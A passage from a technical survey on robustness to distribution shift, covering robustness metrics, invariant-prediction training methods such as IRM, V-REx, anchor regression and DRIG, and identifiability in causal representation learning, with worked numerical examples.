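Effective robustness does separate them, but it depends on the choice of reference models. The table uses shrunken copies of the ordinary predictor, c(X₁ + X₂)/2 with c between 0 and 1. A predictor's score is the new-domain error of the copy with the same training error, minus the predictor's own new-domain error. For the causal predictor, whose training error is 1, the matching copy has c ≈ 0.42, and that copy's error rises to 1.04 at d = 1 and 1.40 at d = 3. If the reference models were instead the compromises X₁ + w(X₂ −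 X₁), the causal predictor would be one of them and would score zero.

Real comparisons have the same difficulty. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with networks trained on another collection, YFCC. An ImageNet test set is in-distribution only for the networks trained on ImageNet, so accuracy on it is the wrong baseline for those trained on YFCC.

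Another way to measure robustness is by how fast the loss grows with distance from the training distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) contrasts the worst-case loss within a fixed distance of the training data with a measure called fragility. Fragility is the smallest k for which the loss never exceeds a chosen baseline by more than k times the distance to the new distribution. If the baseline is 1, the distance is |d|, and calibration errors are at most 3, the causal predictor has a fragility of 0 and the ordinary one about 0.58. Without a limit on d, the ordinary predictor has no finite fragility, because d²/4 eventually outgrows any multiple of |d|.

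### Variation and level

A predictor that ignores its input always gives the same output, but it may be useless, and its accuracy can still vary across domains. For example, a rule that labels every chest film healthy would be 98.8% accurate at the NIH and 65.8% accurate at Mount Sinai, because the prevalence of pneumonia differs. Stability can also be a defect. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Some of these maps hardly change when the network changes, which is a reason to distrust them.

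Weak models that do use their input raise the same problem. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict where road users will move next. In one test, they set aside the traffic scenes with the most bystanders (vehicles and people irrelevant to the self-driving car) and deleted the bystanders, which ideally would leave predictions for the car unchanged. They measured error as the distance from the true end point to the nearest of six predicted ones. A naive model that sees neither the map nor other road users had an error of 11.4 metres on familiar scenes and 12.8 metres on the altered ones, a rise of 12%. The error of a network called AutoBot rose by 27%, from 2.6 to 3.3 metres.

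The naive model is far less accurate than AutoBot. Its error rose by a smaller percentage but by more in metres (1.4 against 0.7), so which model is more stable depends on the scale. Navarro and colleagues report two scores for each model. The quality score compares the model's error with that of the naive model, and the stability score compares it with the error of the same network trained and tested without a shift.

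Accuracy under shift has the opposite weakness, since it can be high merely because a model was accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 with one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, even though it is less accurate on both test sets. Someone choosing which of the two to deploy under exactly this shift should still prefer the second.

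Accuracy under the shift still needs to be reported alongside effective robustness, because *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that a model can have high effective robustness and still have low accuracy under the shift. To evaluate changes in training, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy under the shift with the change minus accuracy under the shift without it. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the average relative robustness for one common architecture was −8.5 points.

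Accuracy without a shift can't replace either quantity. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, the policy FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of ordinary trials and the policy π0.5 in 93.3%. When conditions changed during the task, FastWAM's success rate fell to 70.1% and π0.5's only to 73.8%.

### Stability of features and predictions

Robustness can also be measured on features inside the network. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that must grasp objects. The features it computes from an image should depend on shape and weight but not on colour. Their interventional robustness score measures how much a feature Z changes when an intervention changes the irrelevant factors G_J while the relevant factors G_I stay fixed.

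For given values of both groups, they compute the disagreement

dist( E[Z | do(G_I = g_I)], E[Z | do(G_I = g_I, G_J = g_J)] ).

They take the largest disagreement over all values g_J, average it over the values g_I as they occur in the data, and call the result EMPIDA(I, J). The score is

IRS = 1 − EMPIDA(I, J) / EMPIDA(∅, all factors),

where the denominator is the largest deviation of Z from its overall average when nothing is held fixed. A score of 1 means that the irrelevant factors have no effect.

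Suppose shape and colour are independent coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and Z = shape + 0.2 × colour. With the shape fixed, setting the colour moves Z by 0.1 from its average. When both vary, Z averages 0.6 and can differ from that average by up to 0.6. The score is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. The score is undefined for a constant feature, because both deviations are zero.

Suter and colleagues computed the score for five kinds of autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few features. The kind with the highest robustness score (0.72) had the lowest score for predicting the true factors from its features (0.74). A plain variational autoencoder had the lowest robustness score (0.33) but tied for the highest prediction score (0.82). Suter and colleagues suggest setting a minimum robustness score and choosing the most predictive features that meet it. Because the score uses the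 worst case, it can also reveal weaknesses that an average would miss. One feature closely tracked the size of a shape and ranked in the top third on two existing measures of how cleanly a feature captures a single factor, but its robustness score was in the bottom 4% because moving or rotating the shape could change the feature considerably.

Robustness could also be defined as the stability of the predictions themselves. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, object that accuracy measures how well a model performs its task, which is a different property from robustness. A prediction that is wrong both before and after a shift is stable, but it lowers accuracy in both domains. Equal accuracies can also hide changes in individual outcomes. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, turning the camera did not change a robot's success rate, although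 8 of 80 matched runs had a different outcome. Four successes must have become failures, and four failures must have become successes.

The alternative that Carvalho and colleagues propose, posterior agreement, compares the class probabilities that a model assigns to an input x and to its shifted counterpart x′. Up to a constant, the score is

max over β of (1/N) Σₙ log Σₖ p_β(k | xₙ) p_β(k | x′ₙ),

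where k runs over the classes and β controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the top class. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the shift and 0.8 and 0.2 after it, the inner sum is 0.74. If the second pair is 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.26. A larger β raises the sum where the top class stays the same and lowers it where the top class changes, so the best β depends on how often, and how confidently, the model changes its mind.

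Calculating posterior agreement requires no labels, and Carvalho and colleagues report that it also distinguishes between models better than accuracy-based measures do. But a classifier that always gives the same confident answer gets the same maximum score as a perfect one, so evaluators still need labels to measure accuracy. The choice between measuring variation in outputs and variation in scores may not always matter much. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) mainly measures whether a model's outputs stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and it finds similar trends with score-based measures.

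### What a robustness claim has to state

A claim about robustness should name the performance measure as well as the model. In the test with deleted bystanders, the end-point error of one network, MTR, rose by 21% while its rate of predicted collisions fell by 39%, perhaps because fewer road users were left to hit. Reporting only one of these figures would misrepresent how the shift affected MTR.

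The modifier, its range, and what stays fixed while the modifier changes all need to be defined with equal care. The values in a range can also be weighted. Drenkow and colleagues' review describes soft interventions, which replace a factor's distribution instead of fixing its value, for example by making snow as common as clear weather in a set of road scenes. Average accuracy depends on these weights, but worst-case accuracy over the same kinds of weather does not.

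How the results are combined also matters. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) scores each model by its largest degradation over eight fault scenarios, and separately reports its error without faults and in its worst scenario. The worst scenario may differ between models, so their worst-case errors may not describe the same conditions.

Finally, the claim needs a reference point, a scale and a tolerance. For the ordinary predictor, a complete claim would be that its mean squared error rises by at most 0.25 from its training value of 0.5 when the calibration error takes any value between −1 and 1 and every other mechanism stays the same.

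## Training predictors that stay valid across environments

The guarantees for invariant predictors require knowing which features have a stable relation to the label. When this is unknown, training data from several domains, usually called environments in this literature, can help. If a relation differs between two training hospitals, there is little reason to trust it in a third. The methods in this section all start from labelled examples grouped by environment, but they differ in what they require to be equal across environments.

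### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the direct causes of Y among the recorded features. For every subset S of the features, their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether

Y = γ·X_S + ε

holds with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of ε in every environment, where ε is independent of X_S. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. The output is the intersection of all the sets that pass.

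Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies much more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, so the empty set fails. Once the test accounts for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two kinds of data no longer differ significantly, so the set containing only that gene passes.

If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the intersection is a direct cause of Y. Unless the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes, that set is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can contain only direct causes. Testing thousands of other sets therefore does not weaken the guarantee.

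But the output is often empty. In the two-feature example, suppose the calibration error is d = 0 in one environment and d = 2 in the other. The sets {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} fail because the best prediction from either depends on d. The set {X₁} passes, and so does the empty set, because d has no effect on Y. Their intersection is empty, so the output is too. If the mean of X₁ also rises by 1 in the second environment, the mean of Y rises with it, so the empty set fails and the output is {X₁}. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify, which is always empty with a single environment.

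The guarantee fails if an environment involves an intervention on Y, and the main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable confounds Y with its causes. A researcher with one dataset can split it into artificial environments, but only by a variable that Y does not affect, such as one recorded before Y. Computation is another obstacle, since the number of feature subsets to test doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features. The method hardly makes sense for images, because no individual pixel causes the label.

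### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a method that could learn its own features from pixels. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a network computes features Φ(X) and a final classifier w turns them into a prediction. IRM minimizes

Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

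In other words, fitting a separate classifier to the same features in each environment would not improve prediction in any of them. With squared error, this is true exactly when the average of Y given Φ(X) = z is the same in all environments, for every z that they share. The size of the noise in Y may differ between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not allow.

Each constraint contains a training problem of its own, so solving IRM directly is hard. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ be the whole predictor, and minimizes

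Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the risk in environment e. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For squared error, the derivative is −2E[(Y − Φ)Φ]. The ordinary predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 has Φ = X₁ + (e + n + d)/2 and Y − Φ = (e − n − d)/2, so its derivative is d²/2. This equals 0.5 in both environments, d = 1 and d = −1, so the predictor incurs a penalty. The causal predictor X₁ has error e, which is independent of X₁, so its derivative is zero in every environment.

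### Equal risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a simpler penalty. The method, V-REx, turns the variance of risk from a measure of robustness into a training objective:

Σₑ R_e(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)).

Setting β = 0 gives ERM with equal weight on each environment. With a large β, raising the risk in the easiest environment can lower the objective if it brings the risks closer together.

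The word "extrapolation" comes from a related method that minimizes the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. At d = 0 and d = 2, the ordinary predictor has risks of 0.5 and 1.5. Weighting these by −1 and 2 gives 2.5, the risk this predictor would have at d ≈ 2.8, outside the training range.

The next table shows both penalties for three predictors without an intercept. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the first environment.

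| Environments | Predictor | Risks | IRMv1 derivatives | Variance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, −1 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| d = 1, −1 | (2X₁ + X₂)/3 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| d = 0, 2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 | 0.25 |
| d = 0, 2 | (2X₁ + X₂)/3 | 0.56, 1 | −0.22, 0.67 | 0.049 |
| Any | X₁ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

When the two environments have d = 1 and d = −1, the ordinary predictor has the same risk in both, so V-REx does not penalize it, but IRMv1 does. When they have d = 0 and d = 2, both methods penalize it. Neither method ever penalizes the causal predictor.

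The predictor in the second row, (2X₁ + X₂)/3, is more worrying. ERM yields this predictor on the pooled data from d = 1 and d = −1. It uses the unstable feature but incurs neither penalty, and its training risk is lower than that of the causal predictor, X₁, so both methods rank it above X₁ however large λ and β are. Its error in a new domain is (5 + d²)/9, which exceeds 1 when |d| is above 2.

The two environments are mirror images, and both penalties depend on d only through d². Choosing d = 0 and d = 2 instead helps only if the predictor has no intercept. An intercept can shift the two calibration errors to −1 and 1, as in the predictor (2X₁ + X₂ − 1)/3, and the penalties vanish again. Adding a third environment, such as d = 5, prevents this because no number is equally far from 0, 2 and 5.

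The V-REx paper proves that, for linear models, equal risks across environments identify the direct causes of Y if the environments include three distinct interventions on each feature. The proof uses the fact that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. The theorem also assumes that the data include all the causes of Y, that no environment intervenes on Y, and that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes in every environment.

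Exactly equal risks also require an infinite β. With d = 0 and d = 2 again, and predictors of the form X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁) with no intercept, V-REx gives the w that solves w + βw³ = 1/4. This w, the weight on the instrument, is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.11 at β = 100 and still 0.03 at β = 10,000.

V-REx can favor a non-causal predictor when Y is noisier in some environments than in others. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and X₂ equals Y plus standard normal noise. The causal predictor, X₁, has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalizes it. Predicting Y by X₂ alone has a risk of 1 in both environments and incurs no penalty, although this predictor would fail if X₂ came from a miscalibrated instrument. IRMv1 does better here because it penalizes nonzero derivatives, and the derivative for X₂ alone is 2 in each environment.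 The only linear predictors without an intercept that have zero derivative in both environments are X₁ and the constant zero.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when only P(X) changes across environments. In that case the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM reduces to ERM. V-REx can still improve a limited-capacity network's performance in the environments where it does worst, because it equalizes risk across environments.

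### What one derivative leaves out

The mirror-image failure is partly due to IRMv1 rather than IRM itself. In environment d, the average of Y given that (2X₁ + X₂)/3 equals z is (12/11)(z − d/3). At z = 0 this is −0.36 for d = 1 and 0.36 for d = −1. The best classifier on this feature therefore differs between the two environments, so full IRM excludes the feature. IRMv1 misses this difference because it only checks whether multiplying the output by a constant would lower the loss.

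*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this gap can make the practical method worse than ERM. In its example, Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. The feature X₂ differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

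Full IRM ignores X₂ and predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to X₁. The version with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates, predicts about 0.96 in the direction of X₁ when the features agree and 0.29 when they disagree. These predictions are not the best ones in either training environment. When the features agree, the true average of Y in the direction of X₁ is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it is 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are therefore slightly too high when the features agree, which is the common case, and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the derivative.

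In the test environment, the features disagree 82% of the time, and the right prediction is then 0.98 instead of 0.29. The loss there is 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear version. All three predictors always choose the same class as X₁, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment, and only the confidence of their predictions suffers in this example. Kamath and colleagues prove that such failures can persist even with infinitely many training environments. They also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because features invariant in the population are not exactly invariant in finite data.

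The linear version does find the same predictor as full IRM when X₁ is wrong 25% of the time and X₂ is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. With the same training data, ERM follows X₂ and gets the class wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. These are the proportions in Colored MNIST, the task with red and green handwritten digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM.

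### How many environments

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM transfers to new environments if there are enough training environments and they are sufficiently different. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs), the proof requires about d − r + d/r training environments. With 1,000 inputs and a rank of 10, that is 1,090. They note that two environments often suffice in practice, and they leave the nonlinear case open.

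*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper threshold for a classification problem. Each input is a mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d_e environmental features, whose average for each class varies between environments. If the mixture is linear, the best solution to IRM is the optimal invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, the best solution generally relies on environmental features, because this lowers the training risk without violating the constraint.

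For example, suppose a label Y is −1 or 1 and X-rays carry two marks, each with independent unit-variance noise. The marks average 2Y and 0 at the first hospital, and 0 and 2Y at the second. Neither mark is stable, but their sum has an average of 2Y and a variance of 2 at both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both. IRM's invariance condition therefore allows a classifier that uses the sum, even though the sum is pure noise at a third hospital that uses neither mark. Including that hospital in training would show that the sum is not stable, because there would then be three environments for two environmental features.

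When the mixture is nonlinear, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and makes the same predictions as ERM everywhere else. By their formulas, with two training environments and 100 environmental features of unit noise, such a predictor can depart from the invariant predictor on about 4 in a million training inputs. In a new environment 3.4 standard deviations away from the training averages in every feature, it makes the same predictions as ERM on about 98% of inputs. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, nearly all its predictions are wrong.

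The non-invariant predictor's IRMv1 penalty is tiny, and ordinary amounts of data could not distinguish it from the invariant predictor. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not whether training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar objectives.

A network can satisfy IRM's constraint even more simply when inputs reveal their environment, because the constraint only compares environments at feature values they share. A sufficiently flexible network can then learn a separate rule for each environment. The best predictor on the pooled data is also the best in every environment, so IRM and IRMv1 leave it unchanged. This is a realistic problem, since Zech and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital from almost any chest X-ray.

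### How different the environments are

Two very different hospitals are more informative than two nearly identical ones, but a count of environments does not distinguish the two cases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) measures how much environments differ. In its main model, the d features consist of a k-dimensional invariant part and d − k spurious features. In environment e, each spurious feature equals μ_e Y plus noise, where the strength μ_e can differ by feature and environment. The diversity γ is the largest difference between two environments in the strength of any one spurious feature.

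If the strengths are the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. Otherwise the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Well below this threshold, every method has a large error in the worst case. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples, which is proportional to k(d − k)/γ² and does not depend on how many environments supply them. Halving the diversity quadruples the total.

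In this sense the diversity of the environments matters more than their number, but at least d − k + 1 are still needed, because the formula assumes that they differ in every spurious direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement of more than d_e environments is the same threshold in different notation. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

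Their simulations, for example, typically used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only 4 environments, but each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method selected from 20% to 100%, and raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The first gain is larger partly because it started from a lower baseline, so these results don't show which change helps more.

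Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity before blaming the training method for a failure. They compute the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then take the median over features. This estimate suits their model but would miss the shifts in the two-feature example, because a constant calibration error does not change the correlation between X₂ and Y. The estimate would be zero no matter how much d varied.

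### When the search is too hard

Finding an invariant predictor may take too much computation in practice, even with enough data from diverse environments. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under a certain assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it from that many examples.

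The assumption concerns a prediction problem without environments. An efficient sampler generates labelled examples, and the label depends on the features only through one hidden combination of a few of them. Exhaustive search can find this combination from polynomially many examples. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rough approximation to it with constant probability.

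Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Many researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the group is small enough. But Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this, so a reader can accept that planted clique is hard and still doubt the assumption.

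The construction draws fresh examples from the sampler in each environment and adds one spurious feature, equal to μ_e Y plus noise. Two environments with different values of μ_e are enough to show that this feature is spurious. An algorithm that efficiently recovered the invariant direction would also recover the hidden combination, which contradicts the assumption.

These problems are hard because the useful signal is hard to find, and it would be just as hard to find if the spurious feature were absent. The result therefore rules out an efficient method that works on every identifiable problem, but it does not show that removing spurious correlations is hard in typical data. Efficient methods can succeed when, for example, spurious features have visibly unstable correlations with the label and invariant features do not.

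In the simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search has only 4,845 sets to check when 4 of 20 features are invariant, but would have more than 10⁴¹ if 40 of 200 were.

### Protection against bounded shifts

*Anchor regression* (2018) aims for less than full invariance. An anchor is a variable that records where the training data came from, such as an experimental batch or a period, and that none of the modelled variables influences. When the anchor is the environment, the method splits each residual r = Y − b·X into its average in that environment and the remainder, and minimizes

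E[(r − average of r in its environment)²] + γ E[(average of r in its environment)²].

This γ is a tuning parameter, unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' diversity. At γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalizes predictors whose average error is nonzero in some environments.

V-REx and IRMv1 both failed when the training environments had d = 1 and d = −1. In that case, the predictor X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁) has an average residual of −wd, so the objective is (1 − w)² + w² + γw², which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γ). This is the minimax weight for calibration errors of size at most √γ. With γ = 4 we get w = 1/6, the weight found earlier for |d| ≤ 2, even though the training data only had errors of size 1. As γ grows, the predictor approaches X₁.

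Anchor regression also allows the environments to affect Y directly. Suppose the instrument is well calibrated and the equation for Y shifts by 1 or −1 instead. The same calculation gives w = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), or 5/6 at γ = 4, which moves most of the weight from the cause to the effect. This is the right direction because X₂ shifts with Y and X₁ does not. The method doesn't need the causal graph to do this, because it learns the direction of the shift from the training environments.

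Its weakness is that it only uses changes in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to changes in variance with a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). DRIG minimizes

min_e R_e(b) + γ Σₑ ω_e (R_e(b) − min_e R_e(b)),

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. Setting γ = 0 gives least squares on the environment with the lowest risk, and γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data. When environments differ only by additive shifts in the means, and one of them has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

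For example, suppose the instrument is well calibrated in one environment, while in the other its calibration error varies from reading to reading with mean zero and variance 4. The average residual is zero in both environments, so anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares weight of w = 1/4 for every γ. DRIG with equal weights gives w = 1/(2 + 2γ), which is 1/12 at γ = 5. If the variance of the calibration error later rises to 10, the mean squared error is 1.25 for anchor regression, 1 for the causal predictor and 0.92 for DRIG.

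Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case squared error of a linear predictor over a specific set of shifts. Write S⁰ for the matrix of second moments of the noise in a reference environment and Sᵉ for the matrix in environment e. The protected set contains every new noise vector v with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ S⁰ + γ Σₑ ω_e (Sᵉ − S⁰),

where A ≼ B means that no linear combination of the variables has a larger second moment under A than under B. The training environments determine the directions of the protected shifts, and γ determines their size.

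The main theorem behind this guarantee is for linear models and needs a reference environment whose noise is no larger than that of the others in any direction, although Shen and colleagues also prove versions under weaker conditions. Whatever the value of γ, the guarantee doesn't cover shifts in directions that never varied in training. Without data from the new domain, users have to choose γ based on what they know about how large future shifts may be. DRIG recovers the causal predictor as γ grows only if the environments include sufficient interventions on the features and none on Y or hidden variables.

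### Which relation to hold fixed

Invariant causal prediction, IRM and V-REx all look for features for which P(Y | features) is the same in every environment. This is the wrong requirement under label shift. In the earlier example of a shadow on a chest film, the probability of pneumonia given the shadow changes with the prevalence, so a method that requires a stable P(Y | features) would penalize using the shadow, even though it is a real sign of disease.

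Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the right requirement from the data. Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidates for the learned features φ(X) and the environment E:

- φ(X) is independent of E given Y, which suits effects of the label, such as the shadow.
- Y is independent of E given φ(X), which suits causes of the label and is the kind of invariance that IRM seeks.
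- φ(X) is independent of E, which suits a third structure, where a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the features.

Counterfactual-invariance penalties, which discourage predictions from changing when one chosen factor changes, involve a similar choice.

SaCRL measures the violation V_k of each requirement with a statistic that is zero only under independence. It then adds a smooth version of the smallest violation to the prediction loss:

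−(1/β) log Σₖ exp(−βV_k).

During training, requirement k influences the features in proportion to exp(−βV_k). If the violations V_k are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the shares are 66%, 30% and 4% at β = 10, and 98%, 2% and almost nothing at β = 50. β starts small and increases gradually, so that early, unreliable estimates do not determine which requirement dominates. After training, SaCRL returns the requirement with the smallest violation. The idea is that features can satisfy the right requirement and remain useful, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

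This works only if the environments differ in the right ways. If only d changes in the two-feature example, X₁ satisfies all three requirements, so the data cannot identify the structure. Behnam and Wang therefore assume that P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all vary between environments.

On synthetic data, SaCRL chose the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples, but in only 68% with 500 examples when the features were effects of the label. On five tests built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. Behnam and Wang also tried a case with feedback between X and Y, which fits none of the three structures. SaCRL then gave the first two requirements about 42% of the weight each, which was some indication that neither was clearly right.

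The evidence from images is weaker. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the chosen structure depended on which style the researchers held out, and statistical tests rejected all three requirements every time. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL had the highest accuracy of the five methods compared, but its 45% was below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang also chose the weight of the penalty by accuracy in the test domain, which nobody knows before deployment.

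## Recovering causal variables from raw data

Most of the methods above work with features that have already been measured and named. Pixels and words are harder to use because each usually reflects several causal variables. Suppose that in the two-feature example, the data contain only the sum S = X₁ + X₂ and the difference T = X₁ − X₂. A calibration error changes both, so the relation between Y and {S}, {T} or {S, T} differs between domains. Invariant causal prediction therefore finds no causes, even though (S + T)/2 equals X₁. IRM could learn this combination, but it is not designed to recover the variables behind the data.

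*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) points out that most causal research assumes the variables are known. The paper calls the task of discovering these variables from low-level data "causal representation learning."

### What counts as recovering a variable

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, state the problem as follows. Latent (unobserved) variables V₁, …, Vₙ follow a structural causal model, and a mixing function f turns them into the observation X = f(V₁, …, Vₙ). In a photograph, the latent variables might be an object's position and the colour of the light, and f is everything that happens between the scene and the pixels. The aim is to find a function h that undoes f, together with the causal graph of the latent variables. This requires f to be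 invertible, so that two different scenes never give the same image. von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that n is known.

No data can reveal the order or the units of variables that nobody has measured. The latent variables are therefore identifiable if every solution that fits the data distribution perfectly has the form

hᵢ(X) = φᵢ(V_π(i)),

where π reorders the variables consistently with the graph and each φᵢ is an invertible rescaling of a single variable. Returning a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius is acceptable, but returning the sum of temperature and humidity is not. Identifiability assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the solution.

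Researchers often score solutions by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each true variable with a different learned one to maximize the sum of absolute correlations, then take the average over the pairs. A perfect score is 1.

### Why observational data are not enough

Let V₁ and V₂ be independent standard normal variables, and define

Z₁ = (V₁ + V₂)/√2 and Z₂ = (V₁ − V₂)/√2.

Z₁ and Z₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A model that treats them as the latent variables, and converts them back to V₁ and V₂ before applying f, produces exactly the same distribution of images as the correct model, so no number of images can distinguish the two. The wrong model has an MCC of 0.71, although Z₁ and Z₂ together contain all the information about V₁ and V₂.

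The problem extends beyond the normal distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density has infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new variable depends on every old one. They note that real data may have extra structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

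Causal relations between the latent variables add another ambiguity. If V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂, a model can treat the noise terms U₁ and U₂ as the latent variables and include the addition in the mixing function. This model fits the data as well as the true one, but its causal graph has no arrows.

### What interventions, views and time series add

**Interventions.** Suppose a second dataset comes from an intervention that raises the variance of V₁ from 1 to 4 and leaves f unchanged. In the first example, this changes both Z₁ and Z₂ and raises their covariance from 0 to 1.5. An intervention that sets only one of them, independently of the other, could not do this. If we know that each new dataset comes from an intervention on a single latent variable, we can therefore reject the wrong model, even without knowing which variable the intervention changed.

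The intervention must also cut the variable off from its causes. In the second example, if the intervention only changes the variance of U₂, the model without arrows still fits, because in that model the change is an intervention on U₂. If the intervention instead replaces V₂ with fresh noise, U₂ = V₂ − V₁ becomes correlated with U₁, and the model without arrows no longer fits.

The number of interventions needed depends on the other assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two different interventions of this kind on each latent variable suffice when the mechanisms and the mixing function can take almost any form. For two variables, observational data and one intervention on each are enough, barring finely tuned coincidences. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) assume that the latent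 variables follow a linear model with normal noise. They then need only one intervention per variable, for any number of variables, and show that fewer would not suffice. A scene with 50 latent variables therefore requires at least 50 interventional datasets, even under these favourable assumptions.

Multiview methods train one encoder for each instrument observing the same system and reward agreement between the encoders' outputs, which leaves only the information that the instruments share. For example, a camera and a light meter pointed at the same lamp both respond to its brightness, but only the camera records its shape, so the encoders keep brightness and drop shape. These methods recover the shared variables as a block, without separating the variables within it.

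In time series where causes precede their effects, the past helps to predict each variable separately. Some methods, such as CITRIS, also use a record of which variable an intervention changed at each step. CITRIS further assumes that variables don't affect each other within a single time step.

### Training for independence under intervention

The task is easier when the training data include labels for the latent variables, because a network then only has to represent them separately. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) gives the example of chest X-rays. Pneumonia can cause fluid around the lungs, but so can other conditions. A network may learn to detect pneumonia partly from the fluid, and its accuracy will drop wherever pneumonia and fluid are no longer linked.

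Call the cause A and the effect B. The training data are mostly observational, with a small share β from interventions that set B independently of A. The method, RepLIn, computes separate features F_A and F_B from each input and minimizes

L_pred + λ_dep L_dep + λ_self L_self.

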